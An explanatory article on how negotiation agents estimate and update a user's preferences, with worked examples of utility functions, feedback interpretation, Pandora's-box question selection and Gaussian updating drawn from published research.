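# How negotiation agents update their model of a user's preferences from outcomes and feedback

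## What the agent knows about its user and what feedback can tell it

A negotiation agent is a program that bargains on behalf of a person or an organisation. It exchanges offers with a counterparty (another person, a firm or another program) and decides what to propose, what to accept and when to walk away. Research on such agents goes back to the 1980s. *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) lists high-frequency trading, cloud computing and electricity grids among their uses. AI companies are also rolling out agents that shop online for consumers, though Amazon and some other retailers block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

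To bargain well for a user, an agent needs to know what the user wants, but at the start it knows only part of this. It can learn more by asking the user, observing how they react to offers, and looking at how earlier deals turned out. The agent has to interpret all of this evidence, because the same reaction can have several causes.

### Putting a number on a deal

Suppose Nadia's washing machine has broken and she asks an agent to buy a new one. She has already picked the machine, so only the price and the delivery date are left to negotiate. Sellers charge between $400 and $800 and deliver in 1 to 11 days.

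Researchers describe what she wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible deal a number for how much she values it. The usual version is the linear additive utility function, which Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues, in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, define in the standard way. Each negotiated term, or issue, has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each possible setting of an issue has a value, here between 0 and 1. The utility of a deal is the sum of weights times values:

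U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Nadia has a family's laundry piling up, so her issue weights are 0.7 for delivery and 0.3 for price. Her value for price falls in a straight line from 1 at $400 to 0 at $800, and her value for delivery falls from 1 at one day to 0 at eleven days. Buying nothing and going to the launderette is worth 0.2 to her. This utility of walking away is her reservation value, and the agent should not accept a deal worth less to her.

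| Deal | Value of price | Value of delivery | Utility to Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: $700, in 2 days | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.705 |
| Cheap: $440, in 9 days | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Bad: $700, in 10 days | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.145 |
| No deal | – | – | 0.2 |

The user prefers the fast deal to the cheap one, although the fast deal costs $260 more, and she prefers no deal to the bad one.

The additive form is appealing largely because it needs few numbers. Ten issues with five settings each make almost ten million possible deals, but ten weights and fifty values are enough to score them all. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) describes additive models as by far the most common in practice. However, they leave out any dependence between issues. If Nadia lives on the fourth floor, she may care little about quick delivery unless someone also carries the machine upstairs, and separate weights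 for the two issues can't express that. Generalised additive models can, because they score groups of issues together, but they need more information from the user.

The simple form is still used to test agents built on language models. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) sets up a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery days, down payment and warranty. Each side has a private weighted sum over those terms, plus a walk-away value.

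### The user model, the opponent model and the strategy

The agent has only an estimate of Nadia's actual 0.3 and 0.7, called the user model. This may be a single best guess, or it may include the agent's uncertainty. Baarslag and Kaisers, for example, represent it as a probability distribution over the utilities that the user might assign to each deal. A language-model agent may have no explicit utility function. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts classic agents, which designers equip with utility functions, with language models that bargain by framing, conceding and appealing to fairness. What such a language-model agent has learned about Nadia is in its instructions and the record of their conversation. This is still a user model, and it can be just as wrong as an explicit one.

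The agent also needs an opponent model, its estimate of what the counterparty wants or will accept, and a bargaining strategy for turning the two estimates into moves. A formula from 2015 keeps the three apart neatly. Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, value the proposal of a deal as

p × U + (1 − p) × α

Here p, from the opponent model, is the probability that the counterparty accepts. U, from the user model, is the deal's utility to the user. α, from the strategy, is the utility the agent still aims to get if the counterparty refuses and bargaining continues.

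Say that the agent has Nadia's weights right, gives the fast deal a 30% chance of acceptance and the cheap deal a 90% chance, and sets α at 0.4. Proposing the fast deal is then worth 0.49 and proposing the cheap one 0.41, so the agent asks for fast delivery. Now suppose that it switches to the cheap deal. There are at least three possible reasons:

- Sellers have refused similar requests, and the agent has cut the chance of acceptance for the fast deal to 1%. Proposing it is now worth 0.40.
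- The deadline is close, and the strategy has lowered α to 0.2, Nadia's walk-away value. The fast deal drops to 0.35 and the cheap one to 0.39.
- The agent has come to think that her weights are the other way round, 0.7 for price and 0.3 for delivery. The fast deal is then worth 0.41 to propose and the cheap one 0.66.

These three cases look identical to an observer. Only in the last has the agent changed its estimate of what Nadia wants, and the new estimate is wrong. In the other two, it may be doing what she would want by settling for the second-best option when the best is unavailable.

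In Baarslag and Gerding's approach, the counterparty's offers and rejections update the opponent model, and the user's answers update the user model. An agent should therefore not treat a seller's acceptance as evidence of Nadia's preferences.

### Four kinds of feedback

| Feedback | What it is evidence of | What else could have produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a question | How the user ranks the deals in the question, and so which weights are possible | A guess, a misunderstanding, the wording of the question, impatience |
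| Correction or veto of an offer | The offer falls short of something the user wants or expects | Hope of a better offer, a term nobody had mentioned, a first choice that is out of stock |
| Rating of a finished deal | How satisfied the user is | Feelings about the process or the seller, a comparison with what the other side got |
| Bare result: deal or no deal, and the terms | What the counterparty would accept, and how the strategy performed | A deadline, luck, an error in the user model that steered the agent towards those terms |

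A user's answers are the most direct evidence of their preferences, provided the question suits them. Nadia does not know that her price weight is 0.3. Magra, Baarslag and Spreij, in *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, call it counterintuitive to ask people for weights, and have the agent ask which of two deals they prefer instead. If Nadia picks the fast deal over the cheap one, her price weight must be below about 0.52. This rules out nearly half the range, but cannot separate 0.3 from 0.5. The inference relies on a truthful answer, which Magra and colleagues assume. Each question uses up some of the user's patience, so the agent has to decide when asking is worth it.

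Vetoes are harder to interpret, though they look just as direct. Suppose Nadia turns down the cheap deal, and the agent concludes that she likes it less than no deal. No weights are consistent with that conclusion, because at a price weight of w the deal is worth 0.2 + 0.7w to her, which is never less than her walk-away value of 0.2. If the agent keeps the conclusion anyway, it has to raise its estimate of her walk-away value, and it will then reject deals she would have accepted. She more likely turned the deal down because she thinks the agent can get a better one.

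A user's corrections can also be ambiguous. *ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark that tests shopping and travel agents on simulated users, includes "unachievable preferences," where the user wants something unavailable and has to accept an alternative. In one scenario, a shopper wants strawberry protein powder but will settle for vanilla. If the agent records a taste for vanilla, it mistakes a limit on the shop's stock for a preference. The benchmark also distinguishes hard requirements from soft ones, which leave the user less satisfied if unmet but do not ruin the purchase. A terse "no, the other one" gives the agent little evidence of which kind it missed.

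When people rate a deal, they rate more than its terms. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues draw on psychological research that found four influences on whether people accept an agreement: feelings about the material outcome, about themselves (such as whether they lost face), about the process and about the relationship with the other side. If Nadia gives the fast deal two stars because the seller was rude, an agent that moves weight from delivery to price has misinterpreted her rating. The rating is still useful, since she may well care about how sellers treat her, but the two-issue function can't represent that preference.

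An agent learns least about its user from outcomes alone. In *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2020), the agent estimates the user model once, before bargaining starts. When it closes a deal, it computes the reward from that estimate, discounted for time, and uses the reward to tune a threshold below which it neither proposes nor accepts offers. This is a sensible way to improve a strategy, but if the agent has Nadia's weights reversed, it scores the cheap deal at 0.69 and the fast one at 0.445, before the discount, and learns to hold out for a low price even when that means late delivery. More deals would not expose the mistake, because the agent scores them all with the same wrong weights. It can learn about Nadia from a finished purchase only if she reacts to it, such as by complaining or returning the machine.

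### How a user model comes to be wrong

If the agent has the weights reversed, the error could have any of four causes, and the right fix depends on which one it is.

Nadia may have typed "find me a good price on this machine" and left out the date. If she already has a preference about the date, the agent can learn it by asking. *ACCORD* also describes triggered preferences, which form only when the agent shows the user something new. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates cannot ask for them, and no direct question would reveal the preference. Similarly, Nadia might see an offer that includes removal of her old machine and realise that she wants that too, so the agent should add removal as a third issue. If removal takes a weight of 0.2 and her other priorities keep their proportions, price drops from 0.3 to 0.24 and delivery from 0.7 to 0.56. These lower weights don't mean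 she has changed her mind about how price and delivery compare.

Nadia may also have told the agent something inaccurate. Tsimpoukis and colleagues note that users may give wrong answers because they are unsure of their own preferences or know too little about what is under negotiation. Their method can detect when no additive utility function fits all of a user's answers, but it cannot catch an error that is consistent with the other answers. For example, a user who likes to think of herself as thrifty may exaggerate the importance of price every time. Baarslag and colleagues explain that people can reverse their preference between two outcomes depending on whether they see them as gains or losses, and that in a negotiation they often judge outcomes by what the other party seems to be getting. If Nadia sincerely gives conflicting answers under two framings, it is not obvious that either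 one is a mistake.

The third possibility is that what she wants has really changed, which is called preference drift. When she last bought a washing machine, she lived alone above a launderette, and a price weight of 0.7 was right. Baarslag and colleagues warn that an agent that relies on old answers for weeks or months will keep pursuing outdated goals.

Finally, the agent's own updates may have made its user model less accurate. Nadia said at the outset that delivery mattered most, and it still does. But sellers kept agreeing to cheap, slow deals, and the agent may have counted each one as a sign of what she likes. Or it may have overreacted to a single bad rating because its gain was too high. The gain is the fraction of the gap between predicted and actual feedback by which the agent adjusts its estimate. Model drift is a change in the user model that isn't explained by a change in the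 user.

Preference drift and model drift are easy to confuse because in both, the agent's estimate moves away from what the user first said. If Nadia's preferences have changed, her early answers are misleading and the agent should discount them, but if the agent's updating went wrong, those answers are the best evidence it has. The agent can't tell which happened from the history of its own estimates, though new evidence from Nadia might show it.

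### Why researchers took the utility function as known

For a long time the field mostly set these problems aside. Baarslag's thesis, *What to Bid and When to Stop*, divides a negotiation strategy into a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance strategy, and treats the agent's own preferences as an input. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly tournament that began in 2010, also treated them as an input. Under the ANAC (2018) rules, each agent had its own weighted-sum utility function.

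Baarslag and Kaisers observed in 2017 that the vast majority of leading agents took the user model as "given and fully specified". This assumption made sense for comparing strategies in a tournament, because when every agent has a complete model of its user's preferences, differences in score reflect differences in bargaining. Baarslag and colleagues, looking back the same year, called it sound to study the parts of the problem separately first. But agents built this way were hard to use for real people. A user has to supply the specification somehow, answering questions is a nuisance, and a negotiation over several issues allows far too many packages to ask about each.

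In 2019, ANAC dropped the assumption that an agent knows exactly what its user wants. The organisers' announcement, *Tenth International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition* (2019), explains that agents lack this knowledge in most realistic settings. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020) adds that people do not necessarily know their own utility function either. Each agent in the main league received only a ranking of some possible deals, from worst to best, and had to reconstruct the rest of the user's preferences. The organisers scored its agreements on the full utility function, which the agent never saw.

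That step was limited, because the organisers generated the rankings from the true function. An agent could lack information but never receive a false answer, and the set-up didn't include users who change their minds. Some newer work on elicitation (asking users questions to improve the user model) makes the same simplification. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes that the user has a single true utility function, answers without error and has her answers recorded correctly.

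## Deciding when to ask the user during a negotiation

At each turn of a negotiation, the agent must either ask the user a question, which uses up some of her patience, or act on what it already knows. In 2015, Baarslag and Gerding worked out a rule for this choice that is provably optimal in a simplified setting. Later researchers have tried to make the setting more realistic.

### Putting a price on a question

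For each possible deal, the agent starts with a probability distribution over the deal's utility to the user, a probability p that the counterparty would accept it, and a user bother cost for asking about it. The bother cost is in the same units as utility, so a question with a bother cost of 0.2 is as bad for the user as getting a deal worth 0.2 less. If the agent asks, it learns the deal's exact utility. Its final score is the utility of the agreement, or the reservation value if there is none, minus the total bother cost of its questions.

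Baarslag and Gerding let the agent propose or accept only deals it has asked the user about, because a deal of unknown utility could be worse than walking away.

Once the agent knows a deal's utility U, proposing it is worth v = pU + (1 − p)α, where p is the probability that the opponent accepts and α is the agent's aspiration level, the utility it expects to get after a refusal. The agent sets α with a bargaining tactic, which typically starts it high and lowers it to the reservation value by the deadline. Calculating α instead would mean working backwards through every possible future exchange of offers, and there are far too many.

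Before the agent asks about a deal, v is uncertain. Call this uncertain value x and the cost of the question c. The agent then gives the deal an index z, which is the solution to

E[max(0, x − z)] = c

The left-hand side is the average amount by which x exceeds z, counting zero when it doesn't. If the agent's best option were worth exactly z, asking about the deal would gain it c on average, which equals the cost of asking. So the question is worth asking if the agent's best option is worth less than z, and not if it is worth more.

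The agent asks about the deal with the highest index, as long as that index is higher than the value of its best available option. It then updates the best option and repeats. When no remaining index is higher, it stops asking and takes the best option, which may be to walk away. An answer about one deal doesn't change the other indices, so the agent only has to calculate and sort them once, before it starts asking.

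### Alice's software purchase

Baarslag and Gerding illustrate the rule with Alice, whose agent is buying software for her. The supplier has proposed two packages, and the agent could request a third, which the supplier has a 50% chance of accepting. Having no software has a utility of 0.2 for Alice, and each question the agent asks her lowers her utility by 0.2. The negotiation is almost over, so α is also 0.2. Within each range below, all utilities are equally likely.

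| Offer | Utility to Alice | Chance of acceptance | Value of sending it | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0 to 1 | 0.37 |
| Ambitious | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Safe | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.30 |

For the risky offer, the average excess over z is (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives z = 1 − √0.4, or about 0.37. The values of the other two offers always lie above their indices, so their average excess is the mean minus z. Each index is therefore the mean minus the cost, which is 0.525 − 0.2 = 0.325 for the ambitious offer and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the safe one.

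The agent therefore asks about the risky offer first, even though that offer has the same expected utility as the safe one and could be worse than no software. If Alice values the risky offer above 0.325 (a 67.5% chance), the agent accepts it and asks nothing more. Otherwise, the agent asks about the ambitious offer and then proposes it, whatever she answers. It never asks about the safe offer.

This plan averages 0.353 after subtracting the penalty for asking questions, compared with 0.325 for starting with the ambitious offer and 0.30 for starting with the safe one. The risky offer is the best one to ask about because a very good answer ends the search, and after a bad one the agent can still turn to the ambitious offer.

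### Why the rule is optimal

The rule comes from an economics paper, Weitzman's (1979) *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In it, Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown value, and must pay a fee to open each one. She can stop at any time and keep the best prize she has found. Weitzman proved that she should open boxes in descending order of their indices, which he called reservation prices, and stop once her best prize is worth more than every remaining index. Baarslag and Gerding prove their result by showing that their problem is the same as Pandora's. A deal the agent hasn't asked about is a closed box, the bother cost is the fee, and the value of sending the deal is the prize.

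Weitzman's proof is long, but *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a later one by Kleinberg and colleagues that is easier to follow. It caps each deal's value at its index, so if the risky offer turns out to be worth 0.9, it counts as only 0.37. The index is defined so that the value above the cap equals, on average, the cost of the question. An agent that always takes a deal when its value exceeds the cap therefore recovers the cost of its questions and is left with the capped value. An agent that finds such a deal but chooses another bears the cost of the question without getting the value above the cap. So no strategy can earn more on average than the highest capped value, and the index rule earns exactly that because it stops as soon as it finds a value above the cap. In Alice's case, the highest capped value averages 0.353, the same as the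 figure above.

The proof covers one round of questioning, with p and α held fixed. What the agent learns about a deal may also help it in later rounds, but the rule leaves out this benefit because it assigns every refusal the value α, however many other deals the agent knows about. The rule is therefore the best way to choose questions for a given bargaining tactic, but not necessarily the best way to negotiate.

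### The simulation

Baarslag and Gerding tested the rule in 200 simulated scenarios, each with ten possible deals. They set the reservation value at 0.25 and varied the cost of a question from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The simulated counterparty accepted only a fixed set of deals, and the agent had either 10 or 100 rounds to reach an agreement. They ran every negotiation ten times, with α at zero and with three tactics that lowered α at different speeds.

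They compared the index rule with four others:

- ask about a random deal in every round
- ask about all the deals
- ask about the deals with the highest expected value minus cost
- do the same, but also ask about every deal the counterparty proposes

The index rule did significantly better than all four at costs between 0.1 and 0.7. At zero cost, it did exactly as well as asking about everything. Its score fell slowly as the cost rose to about 0.65, at which point the best course was to ask nothing and walk away with 0.25. The two rules based on expected value came second. They choose each question without accounting for what the agent could ask next if the answer is disappointing.

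The win over asking about everything is not very informative, since ten questions that each subtract 0.1 use up the entire utility scale. The win over the expected-value rules is better evidence that the index itself helps. However, the simulation drew the true utilities from the agent's own belief distributions and the counterparty's acceptable deals from the agent's estimates of p, so it can't show how the rule performs when the agent starts with wrong beliefs about its user.

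### How much does a question bother someone?

The rule also needs a value for c. Baarslag and Gerding leave measuring it to research on human–computer interaction, but suggest that it could depend on how patient the user is and how often the agent has disturbed her recently. This would be realistic, but c would then depend on what the agent has already asked, whereas Weitzman's proof assumes a fixed cost for opening each box. Beyhaghi and Cai treat costs that don't simply add up as a separate problem.

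One experiment suggests that a bother cost that counts only questions leaves out part of the burden on users. In *An Automated Negotiation Agent for Permission Management*, Baarslag, Alan and colleagues had 66 students negotiate over sharing data from their own phones, such as photos and messages, for money. Half of them had an agent that used the index rule to decide which price quotes to request from the data buyer, rather than which questions to ask the user. The agent then presented the best result as the default setting, without telling users that an agent had chosen it. After the first of eight rounds, these users changed fewer settings than users who were given random defaults. But they reported no less workload, which the researchers attribute to users still checking and amending the settings.

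### Acting without asking

The restriction on deals the agent hasn't asked about can greatly reduce expected utility, as Alice's case shows. Without it, the agent could accept the safe offer immediately, for an expected utility of 0.5, or propose the ambitious one, for 0.525, compared with 0.353 under the optimal rule. Neither could leave Alice worse off than having no software, which is the risk the restriction is meant to prevent. Even asking only about the risky offer, with the ambitious one as a fallback, would yield just 0.44, so without the restriction the agent should not ask her anything.

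However, the problem is much harder when asking is optional. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) explains that the best order for opening two boxes can depend on what was in a third, so no fixed ranking is optimal in general. Beyhaghi and Cai report that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. The better of two simple plans, following Weitzman's rule or taking the box with the highest expected value without opening it, always earns at least half of the optimum. For Alice, the second plan is optimal.

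### Questions with yes-or-no answers

The 2015 rule also assumes that the user can give a deal's exact utility, but few people could say that a software package is worth 0.37 to them. Baarslag and Gerding note that the agent could work out the number from easier questions, such as comparisons, but may need many of them. Mohammad and Nakadai (2019), in *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, point out that much of this effort is wasted, because a single answer may show that one deal is worse than another.

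Baarslag and Kaisers dropped both the need for exact answers and the restriction on unasked deals. Their agent can ask any question with a limited set of answers, such as whether a deal is worth more than 0.75. It makes proposals based on expected utility. To decide whether a question is worthwhile, it plans the rest of the negotiation as a sequence of offers, one for each remaining round, starting with the one that has the highest expected utility. The plan's value is the sum, over all its offers, of the offer's expected utility times the probability that the negotiation ends with that offer. Then

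value of a question = average value of the best plan after the answer − value of the best plan now

The agent asks the question with the largest value minus cost, if the result is positive.

Baarslag and Kaisers give the example of a household agent that trades energy with a neighbour. It can offer battery capacity now, which has a known utility, or energy in 15 minutes, which could have a utility anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Suppose that the battery deal has a utility of 0.7, and that the neighbour has an 80% chance of accepting it and a 50% chance of accepting the later deal. The later deal has the higher expected utility, 0.75, so the agent plans to offer it first and the battery deal second. The plan's expected utility is 0.655.

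Now suppose the agent can ask whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75. If the answer is yes, it keeps its plan. If the answer is no, the later deal's expected utility drops to 0.625, and the agent offers the battery deal first. The average value after the answer is 0.67, so the question is worth 0.015. If the battery deal were only worth 0.6, the agent would start with the later deal whatever the answer, so the question would be worth nothing, even though it would halve the agent's uncertainty about the later deal.

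Baarslag and Kaisers tested their method in three scenarios from the 2012 ANAC tournament. Some rival agents asked a fixed number of questions, each chosen to halve the remaining uncertainty, and another asked none. The new agent did better than the uncertainty-halving agents at every question cost, and significantly better than the agent that asked nothing when a question cost less than 6% of the maximum utility. Above 6%, questions were hardly worth asking, whereas in the 2015 simulation they were worthwhile up to about 65%. The scenarios differ, and a yes-or-no answer contains less information than an exact utility, but much of the gap is probably due to the 2015 restriction on deals the agent had not asked about, which meant that an agent that asked nothing could only walk away.

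The new method is also limited, because it looks only one question ahead. If two questions are useless separately but valuable together, the agent would ask neither. Planning over all possible series of questions is computationally infeasible, but Baarslag and Kaisers note that the agent could evaluate small bundles of questions if it used more computation.

Mohammad and Nakadai improved the choice of questions by enabling the agent to calculate the best cut-off for each deal. Baarslag and Kaisers's agent picks from a fixed list, with cut-offs such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In the energy example, the best cut-off is 0.7, the utility of the battery deal. The question then amounts to asking which of the two deals the user prefers, and its value rises from 0.015 to 0.016. Learning the later deal's exact utility would be worth no more than 0.016, because the agent only needs to know which deal to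 offer first.

The gains in their experiments were small too. They used ten ANAC scenarios with between 11 and 1,001 possible deals, and costs per question from 0 to 0.1. Their method did better than the 2015 rule, and the difference was significant except at costs below 0.01. Its advantage over a faster version of Baarslag and Kaisers's method was significant only at costs below 0.035. In separate tests on random scenarios with ten deals, all the methods except random questioning did about equally well. The methods that calculate the value of each question were more than a thousand times slower than the 2015 rule, which could matter when there are many deals and little time.

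Agents built on language models can use the same calculation. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had the model estimate what the user might want and how she would answer a question. On tasks including flight choice and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The designers still have to set the penalty for asking a question.

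### What one answer says about other deals

Baarslag and Gerding, Baarslag and Kaisers, and Mohammad and Nakadai all assume that the user answers truthfully and doesn't change her mind. If Alice misjudges the risky offer, or comes to like it later, the agent has no reason to ask about it again.

The 2015 rule also treats the deals' utilities as independent, so an answer about one deal doesn't change the agent's estimates for the others. Utilities are rarely independent when deals combine the same few issues. In Nadia's washing machine negotiation, the agent might know how she values each price and each delivery date but not how she weighs price against delivery date. If the price weight is w, the fast deal is worth 0.9 − 0.65w to her. If she could tell the agent that this deal is worth 0.705, the agent could work out that w is 0.3 and then calculate the utility of every other deal. An agent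 that follows the 2015 rule would learn nothing about the cheap deal from her answer and might ask her an unnecessary question about it.

Weitzman recognised this limitation. When rewards are related, opening one box also provides information about others, and he saw no simple rule that would take this into account. Beyhaghi and Cai report a later result by Chawla and colleagues that if the values can be related in arbitrary ways, no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best search in a predetermined order would earn. But a weighted sum over a few issues is a very specific relationship, and the result doesn't rule out good methods for it.

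Baarslag and Kaisers's model allows for related deals in principle, but in their experiments the agent kept separate probabilities for each deal. Mohammad and Nakadai say that their own method, like nearly all others, is limited because it doesn't use the structure of the utility function. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*, by Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag, describes an exception. In their method, one comparison also changes the estimates for other deals, and the model allows for unreliable answers from the user.

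### Asking before the negotiation starts

An agent can also ask its questions before the negotiation starts. This is the only option when bargaining is too fast for people to take part, as in automated energy trading between homes. But the agent then knows less about what the counterparty will accept, so it may ask about differences between offers that never matter.

Magra and colleagues developed a method for this situation that asks about issue weights indirectly. The agent only has to know the best and worst setting of each issue for the user. It first asks the user to choose between a deal that is best on one issue and worst on all others and a deal that is best on a second issue and worst on all others. Nadia, for example, chooses between paying $400 with an 11-day wait and paying $800 with a one-day wait. She picks the fast delivery, so delivery has the larger weight. If removal of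 the old machine is a third issue, the agent adds it to the deal she rejected and asks her to choose again. If she still picks the fast delivery, delivery has more than half of the total weight.

If all combinations of weights are equally likely at the start, each answer rules out exactly half of those that remain. With five issues, four questions leave one-sixteenth of the combinations, whatever the user's weights are. No other method can guarantee a larger reduction with the same number of yes-or-no questions, though one may do better by luck. Magra and colleagues compared their guarantee with the results of random questions, excluding questions whose answers the agent could already infer. For three to eight issues, the random questions did no better than the guarantee in about 74% to 90% of cases.

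They did not test whether the agent then gets better deals. Baarslag and Kaisers's results give some reason to doubt that it does, since their uncertainty-halving agents did worse than the one that considered how an answer would affect its offers. But those agents asked about one deal at a time, whereas an answer about weights helps the agent estimate the value of every deal.

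## Estimating a whole utility function from a few answers

A user can judge a handful of deals, but her agent may have to compare thousands, so it needs to estimate what the rest are worth to her from her answers about those few. Tim Baarslag, of the Dutch research institute CWI, has worked on three agents that do this. One fits a utility function to a ranking of deals. Another also tracks how uncertain its estimates are. The third learns from the offers that people accept and reject, and it is the only one that its designers tested on people.

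### Turning a ranking into numbers

Tsimpoukis and colleagues designed their agent for an energy cooperative whose members trade electricity. Two homes negotiate the type of energy and how much one sells to the other in each time slot, up to 3 kilowatt-hours in either direction. There are 147 possible deals with two time slots and 7,203 with four. The user ranks some of these deals and tells the agent which of all the possible deals would be best.

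The agent doesn't estimate issue weights and values separately. It estimates their product, which is the amount that each setting contributes to the utility of a deal. When Nadia buys her washing machine, for example, a price of $400 contributes 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and delivery in six days contributes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A deal's utility is the sum of its contributions, so every comparison becomes a linear inequality. If Nadia would rather pay $800 for delivery in one day than $400 for delivery in six days, then

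c($800) + c(1 day) − c($400) − c(6 days) ≥ 0

where c is the contribution of a setting. With her actual preferences, the left-hand side is 0 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.35 = 0.05. A ranking of 50 deals provides 49 inequalities like this, one for each pair of neighbours in the ranking.

The agent then uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution under linear constraints. It gives each inequality a slack variable, the amount by which the estimates violate it, or zero if they satisfy it. If the estimates made the $400 deal worth 0.08 more than the $800 deal, for example, the slack would be 0.08. The agent looks for non-negative contributions that minimize the total slack. Setting every contribution to zero would make the total slack zero, so Tsimpoukis and colleagues also require the user's best deal to have a utility of 1.

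The inequalities allow ties, so an estimate that gives every deal a utility of 1 satisfies all of them, even if the user has contradicted herself. A designer can prevent this by requiring the preferred deal's utility to be higher by a small margin, such as 0.01. Suppose a user prefers deal A to B, B to C and C to A. Without the margin, the agent can treat the three deals as equally good, and the total slack is zero. With the margin, the total slack is at least 0.03, so the agent can detect the contradiction.

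### How many comparisons the agent needs

Tsimpoukis and colleagues tested the method on simulated users with known utility functions. It was much more accurate than a simple scoring rule that gives more points to the settings in higher-ranked deals. The method's accuracy rose steeply with the first few comparisons, and with about 50 ranked deals it put almost all the possible deals in the right order.

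In the larger scenario, 50 deals are less than 1% of the total. The agent can manage with so few because the number of deals grows much faster than the number of contributions it has to estimate. Going from two time slots to four multiplies the number of deals by 49 but increases the number of contributions only from 17 to 31.

The agent learned even faster when it already knew the values for each issue and only had to find the weights. Much of its accuracy came from those values. With no comparisons and all five weights set to 0.2, the estimated utilities already had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the true ones.

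The researchers also had the agent negotiate for 180 rounds while gradually lowering its demands. As the ranking grew from 10 deals to 50, its offers came to match those of an agent that knew the true utility function. At 50 deals, the differences totaled 0.120 over the whole negotiation, or less than 0.001 per round. The scoring rule's differences totaled 2.564, or about 0.014 per round, so even this cruder method was not far off by this measure. The counterparty never accepted an offer, which let the researchers observe the full sequence. The test shows that the agent made the right demands, but it doesn't show that the agent reached better deals.

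Ranking 50 deals may also be more work for the user than it appears. If the agent builds the ranking by asking the user to compare two deals at a time, it typically needs more than 200 questions, which is a lot for a trade of a few kilowatt-hours.

In the simulations, even when the agent had a complete ranking, its estimated utilities were in the right order but not exact. These errors can affect what the agent proposes, because whether a deal is worth the risk of refusal depends on how much the user prefers it to the alternatives. Suppose the agent estimates Nadia's price weight at 0.5 instead of 0.3. It still correctly ranks the fast deal ($700, in 2 days) above the cheap one ($440, in 9 days), but only by 0.575 to 0.55. As before, the fast deal has a 30% chance of acceptance and the cheap one 90%. If the agent expects 0.4 after a refusal, proposing the cheap deal now seems better, by 0.535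 to 0.45, although the fast deal is the better proposal with Nadia's real weights.

Linear programming also gives the agent a single set of contributions, even when many others fit the ranking equally well. The agent then has no measure of how uncertain its estimates are, so it can't tell which to trust.

### Starting from a default

An agent can instead start with a complete estimate and correct it as evidence comes in. Luo, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) developed an early version, default-then-adjust, in *Acquiring user tradeoff strategies and preferences for negotiating agents*. Their program collected students' preferences, which an agent would use to negotiate the rent of a room.

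The program first asked a few questions, such as whether the student minded moving house, to decide which trade-off to work on. If it chose rent and walking distance, it drew a straight line on a graph from £380 a month with no walk to £200 a month with a 30-minute walk. This default treats the two issues as equally important. The program then asked how far the student would walk if the rent fell from £380 to £350, then to £290 and £230. The student answered by dragging points on the line, and could keep changing it until it looked right. Finally, the student adjusted a second curve that showed how satisfied they would be with each combination on the line.

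Forty students and research fellows tried the program and took an average of 14.78 steps to adjust the two curves. Luo and colleagues calculate that with 11 possible rents and 11 distances, their own earlier method would have required 66 answers, and asking about every combination would have required 121. However, they didn't test either of those methods with users. They also counted a result as accurate if the user was satisfied with it, and a user may be satisfied with a default just because it looks reasonable.

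In this method the user makes every correction by hand, and each correction changes only the nearby part of the line. An agent that also tracks its uncertainty can correct its whole estimate after a single answer.

### How one rating changes every estimate

A Gaussian user model stores a variance with each estimate. The larger the variance, the further the true value is likely to be from the estimate.

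As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent predicts a user's rating of a deal by multiplying the value of each of two issues by a coefficient and adding the results. Both coefficients start at a default of 0.5, with a variance of 0.04. The user then rates a deal with issue values of 1 and 0.5 at 0.9. The agent assumes that her ratings contain some random noise, with a variance of 0.01. It updates its model as follows:

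1. It calculates the rating it expected: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The gap between the actual and expected ratings is 0.15.
2. It calculates how much ratings of this deal should vary, given its uncertainty about the coefficients and the noise: 1² × 0.04 + 0.5² × 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06.
3. It calculates the gain for each coefficient, which is the coefficient's variance times the issue value, divided by 0.06. This gives 0.67 for the first coefficient and 0.33 for the second.
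4. It moves each coefficient by its gain times the gap. The first rises to 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.15 = 0.60, and the second to 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.15 = 0.55.
5. It reduces each variance by a fraction equal to the gain times the issue value. The variances fall to about 0.013 and 0.033.

The predicted rating of this deal rises from 0.75 to 0.875. The predictions for all other deals change too, except for a deal with a value of zero on both issues. For example, the prediction for a deal with values of 0.2 and 0.8 rises from 0.50 to 0.56, although the user has never seen that deal.

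The first coefficient moves further because the first issue contributed more to the deal that the user rated. If the agent assumed that her ratings were very erratic, with a noise variance of 0.25, the same rating would move the coefficients by only 0.02 and 0.01. The gains also shrink as the variances of the coefficients do, so after many ratings the agent barely reacts to new ones unless its designer has allowed for preference drift.

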